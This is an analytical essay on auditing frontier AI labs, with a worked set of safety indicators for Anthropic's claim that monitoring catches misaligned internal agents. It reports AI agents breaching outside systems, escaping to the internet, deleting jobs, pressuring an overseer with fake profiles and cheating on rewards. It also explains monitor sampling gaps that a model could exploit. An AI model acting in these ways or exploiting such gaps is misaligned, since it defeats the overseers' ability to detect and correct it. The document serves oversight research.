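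California's SB 53 does not require an audit or assign any outsider to check the numbers developers report. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a legal reason to report accurate numbers.

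The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a selection audit. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions work much like safety performance indicators (SPIs), because the company states in advance what would prove its argument wrong. Officials could ask whether the list is complete and whether anyone measures the conditions on it.

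The Code also generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. In their experience, evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose a standard way to describe levels of access, which would at least let readers see how much an evaluator could have found.

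Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor will examine, so a company could fulfill it by having an auditor check the accuracy of a few benchmark scores.

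### Too few auditors

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but don't examine the rest. He still prefers the arrangement to none.

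How much a small team limits an audit depends on the type of audit. A small team can audit accuracy by sampling. If 5% of a company's safety figures are wrong, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether the company has published 1,000 figures or 100,000. A small team can also audit compliance by taking a random sample of decisions and following each one through the records.

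A selection audit is harder to do by sampling, because a missing indicator isn't on any list an auditor could sample from. The work depends more on how well the auditor understands the company's systems than on how many documents are reviewed. Six people who know where the model runs and who has access to it might find a serious gap faster than sixty who read reports. They would also need expertise in several fields, since someone who can spot a missing cybersecurity measurement may know little about growing viruses.

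Because qualified independent evaluators are scarce, the EU's Code exempts a signatory from using them if it searches early and still can't find any. Funding may be less of an obstacle than it was. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training people who can judge a frontier developer's safety argument takes longer.

### Access by invitation

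The developer being audited usually decides which auditors get access and what they can see. Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during negotiations. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften criticism. This pressure will probably grow as models become more dangerous, because a finding that a model is unsafe to release could cost the company a lot of money.

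Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest and is stricter than UL 4600, which lets employees act as assessors. But METR's team depends on Anthropic for laptops, office space and permission to continue.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But the law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

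Disclosure reduces the problem without removing it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that the public be told about any redactions or limits on access. If METR had to report that Anthropic had withdrawn METR's access, readers could draw their own conclusions. Private interviews would also help in a case like Cruise's, where many employees knew something the company's official account left out. Having a regulator assign the auditor, or at least approve any replacement, would reduce the problem further.

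### Evidence that nobody else can see

Auditors of frontier AI often see material that a developer has good reason to keep secret. The details of a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge could help an attacker, and publishing the questions could let future models learn the answers. Anthropic gave METR a different reason for its redactions in the November assessment, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

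Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He said METR was completely independent in forming its conclusions, and that many matched his own.

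The argument is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could make the same argument. METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. A second evaluator or a government office with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without publishing the secrets.

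Secrets can also leak from outside auditors. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and restricts who can see the most sensitive material. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

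Secrecy is often less of an obstacle to auditing which indicators a developer chose than to auditing whether the reported values are accurate. A developer can usually disclose that it measures how often red-teamers get past its biology classifiers without disclosing the prompts that worked. The public could then at least see which dangers have an indicator. AI research is an exception, because a developer's choice of what to measure can reveal which methods are speeding up its research.

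### Nothing settled to audit against

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

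This objection is strong against a certificate that a model is safe, but weaker against an audit of which indicators were chosen. UL 4600's assessors also work without pass/fail criteria, judging whether an argument is coherent and what it leaves out. METR did something similar in May, when it found that a survey was poor evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, even though there was no agreed standard for such surveys. But its reviewers needed a conclusion and stated evidence to criticise. If a company publishes only test scores, an auditor has to guess what conclusion they are meant to support.

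Compliance audits are more affected, because vague thresholds and uncertain measurements leave room for honest disagreement. If a policy set its threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic would fall on both sides of it, and the auditor could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed it.

In a November comment that Zvi quotes, Cotra wrote that, in her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic's actual "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, outsiders will struggle to tell who is right, because most of the evidence METR found most informative is still redacted.

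## A worked set of indicators for one AI safety argument

Anthropic sets out its argument as numbered claims in the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 Risk Report, so UL 4600's method can be tried on a real AI safety argument. According to the definition thezvi quotes, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance because it was unethical or illegal. A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it, so Anthropic can't measure the risk directly and has to argue for how large it is.

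### Eight claims and a formula

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February already contained numbered claims. In August, Anthropic connected them with a formula. It divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into three parts: misalignment it has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of inputs ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain situations ("context-dependent"). For each part:

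risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm that precautions fail to prevent

The claims, in shortened form, are:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
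4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this than of Claim 3.
5. Precautions are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic examined are enough to consider. One is a model that copies itself out of the company's control.
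8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Claims 5 and 6 concern the last factor in the formula. If precautions stop 50% of the harm instead of 90%, the remaining risk is five times as large. Claim 1 supports most of the others, because Anthropic often infers that something isn't happening when nobody has seen it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

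### Claim 5.1, on internal use

Claim 5.1 covers catastrophic harm from "reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging, emerging from internal usage". Diffuse sandbagging means that a model holds back its effort across much of the company's safety research. Anthropic argues that if known or context-dependent misalignment causes the harm, it "is likely to be mitigated". This claim matters because Axios reports that Anthropic uses its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, heavily for its own coding, agentic work and data generation.

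The argument for Claim 5.1 has four steps. A model that tries to do harm will probably try more than once, many of the attempts will be monitored, the monitors will probably catch at least one, and staff will then probably stop the harm.

Anthropic's evidence includes its monitoring system, in which other models read samples of internal traffic. According to rud.is, the more thorough of its two monitors reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tool use. Researchers review about 50 of the most concerning cases by hand each week. Anthropic also cites measures that block harmful actions, such as isolated environments and automated review of code changes.

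The second and third steps depend heavily on the sampling rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, and the monitor recognises every attempt it reads. At a sampling rate of 25%, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. At 0.2%, it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 2%, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 1,500 attempts. Anthropic's other monitor reads only what the model writes. It samples 5% of tool-using output with extended reasoning, which gives a 40% chance over ten attempts.

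These figures assume that the model can't tell what the monitors cover. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. If it made all its attempts in those gaps, the monitors would catch none of them, however many it made.

thezvi doubts the argument for another reason. The misalignment that leads to a catastrophe may look like the milder kinds that staff already see and tolerate. A monitor could then flag an attempt without anyone treating it as serious.

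Claim 5.1 is hard to falsify by measurement because it gives no number for "likely". Even a catastrophe that nobody stopped would be compatible with the claim, since likely things sometimes fail to happen. Anthropic's overall rating also depends only loosely on the claims. Anthropic raised it to low mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, while writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". It gave a similar reason when it later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents. Under UL 4600, engineers would have had to find out which claim the incidents falsified. thezvi points out that Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberate misalignment at low, so the total could not have been very low anyway.

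### Five indicators for the claim

The safety performance indicators (SPIs) in this table are examples of what an engineer following UL 4600 could attach to Claim 5.1. They are not Anthropic's. Three thresholds come from figures that Anthropic or OpenAI has published, although neither company uses those figures in quite this way.

| Measure | Threshold | Leading or lagging | Who measures it | Response to a violation |
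|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' potentially impactful actions that monitors read, on the least-covered internal system | At least 25% (Anthropic's rate for common coding agents; illustrative as a minimum) | Leading | Infrastructure staff, from server counts that an auditor checks | Restrict agents on that system until coverage rises |
| Share of planted violations in monitored traffic that never reach a human reviewer | At most 2% (illustrative) | Leading | Testers independent of the monitoring team | Repair the monitors and reopen the claim |
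| Time from a serious alert to the start of human review | At most 30 minutes (adapted from OpenAI's limit for clearing an alert) | Leading | Security staff, from the alert log | Pause the activity |
| Alerts still unreviewed at the end of the week | At most 50 (about one week of Anthropic's manual reviews; illustrative as a limit) | Leading | Safety staff, from the alert log | Add reviewers or reduce agent use |
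| Confirmed unauthorised actions per million agent hours | At most 1 (illustrative) | Lagging | Incident staff, with outside investigators for serious cases | Stop the affected use, find the cause and update the safety case |

A planted violation is a fake one that testers insert into the traffic. They know it is there, so they can count how often the monitors miss it, which is impossible with real violations that nobody has found.

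The testers have to check whether each planted violation reaches a human reviewer, because in Anthropic's system a second stage filters the alerts before anyone reads them. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alerts. If the first stage misses 1.5% of violations and the filter discards half of the rest, about 51% never reach a reviewer, though a test of the first stage alone would show a miss rate of only 1.5%.

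The filter also links the miss rate to the backlog. A manager with 80 unreviewed alerts could get the backlog below 50 by making the filter stricter, but this would discard more true alerts. The backlog is therefore useful as an indicator only alongside the miss rate measured with the same filter settings.

The count of unauthorised actions has to be divided by the fraction of traffic sampled. One confirmed violation in a random 0.2% sample of traffic suggests about 500 in all of it.

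### Three misses in 200 planted tests

Suppose the testers plant 200 violations and three never reach a reviewer. The miss rate is 1.5%, which is below the indicator's 2% threshold.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 0.3% to 4.3%, so the monitors could easily be missing more than 2% of violations. If the true rate were 3%, testers would see three or fewer misses in about 15% of such rounds.

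With 200 tests, the whole interval is below 2% only if there are no misses, and above 2% only if there are at least nine. With one to eight misses, the interval includes 2%, so the tests don't settle whether the miss rate is above or below it.

The auditor should conclude that the tests don't establish whether the monitors meet the limit. A safety case that states as fact that they miss at most 2% of violations goes beyond the evidence. The developer could weaken the statement, for example to a miss rate below 5%, and check whether the argument for Claim 5.1 still works. Otherwise, the developer needs to run more tests.

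The company could also change the rule to require the upper end of the interval to be below 2%, which Koopman and Kane's definition allows. The new rule would put the burden of proof on the company, and three misses in 200 would count as a violation.

To pass the stricter rule with 600 tests, the monitors could miss at most five planted violations. Monitors with a true miss rate of 1.5% would miss nine on average, so they would usually fail. If testers kept observing a 1.5% miss rate, they would need about 3,000 tests to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2%. They should also fix the number of tests in advance, because a company that keeps adding tests until the interval drops below the limit gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

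A 2% limit may be stricter than Claim 5.1 requires, because the claim assumes repeated attempts. With 25% coverage and a 50% miss rate, each attempt has a 12.5% chance of reaching a reviewer, and 23 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one does. An engineer who used the looser limit would have to defend the assumption that a model would try 23 times before it succeeded. That assumption doesn't help when a single action does serious damage at once, because the first attempt has to be caught.

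### The indicators against the events of 2026

Anthropic's breaches of three outside organisations are a hard test for these indicators because nobody noticed the breaches at the time. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

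The coverage indicator would probably have been in violation before the breaches. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. However, the indicator would have helped only if someone had counted evaluations as internal use. The breaches happened in a third party's test environment, so an engineer who read Claim 5.1 narrowly could have left those evaluations out, much as Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms where its biology classifiers were off.

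A case from inside Anthropic fits the claim better. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A coverage count based on server requests rather than monitoring logs would have shown zero coverage of this activity before the deletions.

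The backlog might also have given a warning. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, were multiplying faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and problems arose faster than they could fix them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use. An indicator that counted only monitor alerts would have missed this, so the backlog should include flagged training environments.

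Some experimental evidence suggests that these flaws matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Because every training environment in the experiment was flawed, the result doesn't establish how many flawed environments a developer can tolerate. Clearing the backlog isn't enough, because Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms.

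The miss rate would also have exceeded 2% in the two cases where the second-stage filter discarded most true alerts. But repairing the filter would not have exposed the April breach if no monitor read that transcript.

The indicator for confirmed unauthorised actions would have crossed its threshold only after the actions had happened. Anthropic's count for these evaluations would have been zero until the July review. thezvi puts the number of runs with unintended internet access at 141,006, so three breaches would be about two per 100,000 runs. An auditor would need to know how long the runs lasted to convert that into a rate per agent hour. A lagging indicator of minor violations can also be a leading indicator of worse ones. At OpenAI, the same indicator could have worked earlier, because staff noticed a model's escape to the internet more than a month before the Hugging Face attack.

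The time from alert to review would not have exceeded its 30-minute limit. Anthropic received no alert about the April breach, so there was nothing to time, and Business Today reports that a person began reviewing the alert about OpenAI's September escape within three minutes. A better measure would be the time from the action to when a person learns of it. That was at most about 18 minutes for OpenAI's September escape and roughly three months for Anthropic's April breach.

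All five indicators could have been within their thresholds during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in late July. According to rud.is, those tests produced 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The Institute ran the tests itself and had deliberately given the models internet access, so they fall outside a claim about Anthropic's internal use. rud.is says the incidents occurred in the internal traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, but that is hard to reconcile with another organisation having run the tests. The tests are better evidence about Claim 2, because they show what the models will do.

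The set would also have missed a problem with Claim 1. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning from affecting its rewards in training, so that the reasoning stays readable. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the company estimates that reasoning did affect rewards in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring. Tests that plant fake violations might not reveal the damage, because a fake violation with readable reasoning is easier to catch than a real one by a model that has learned to conceal its reasoning.

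A sixth indicator could track that share directly. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would have met an illustrative limit of 0.5%, and the other four models would not have. Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all of the leaks, but then found more. Its engineers would have needed an automatic check during training to get a warning in time.
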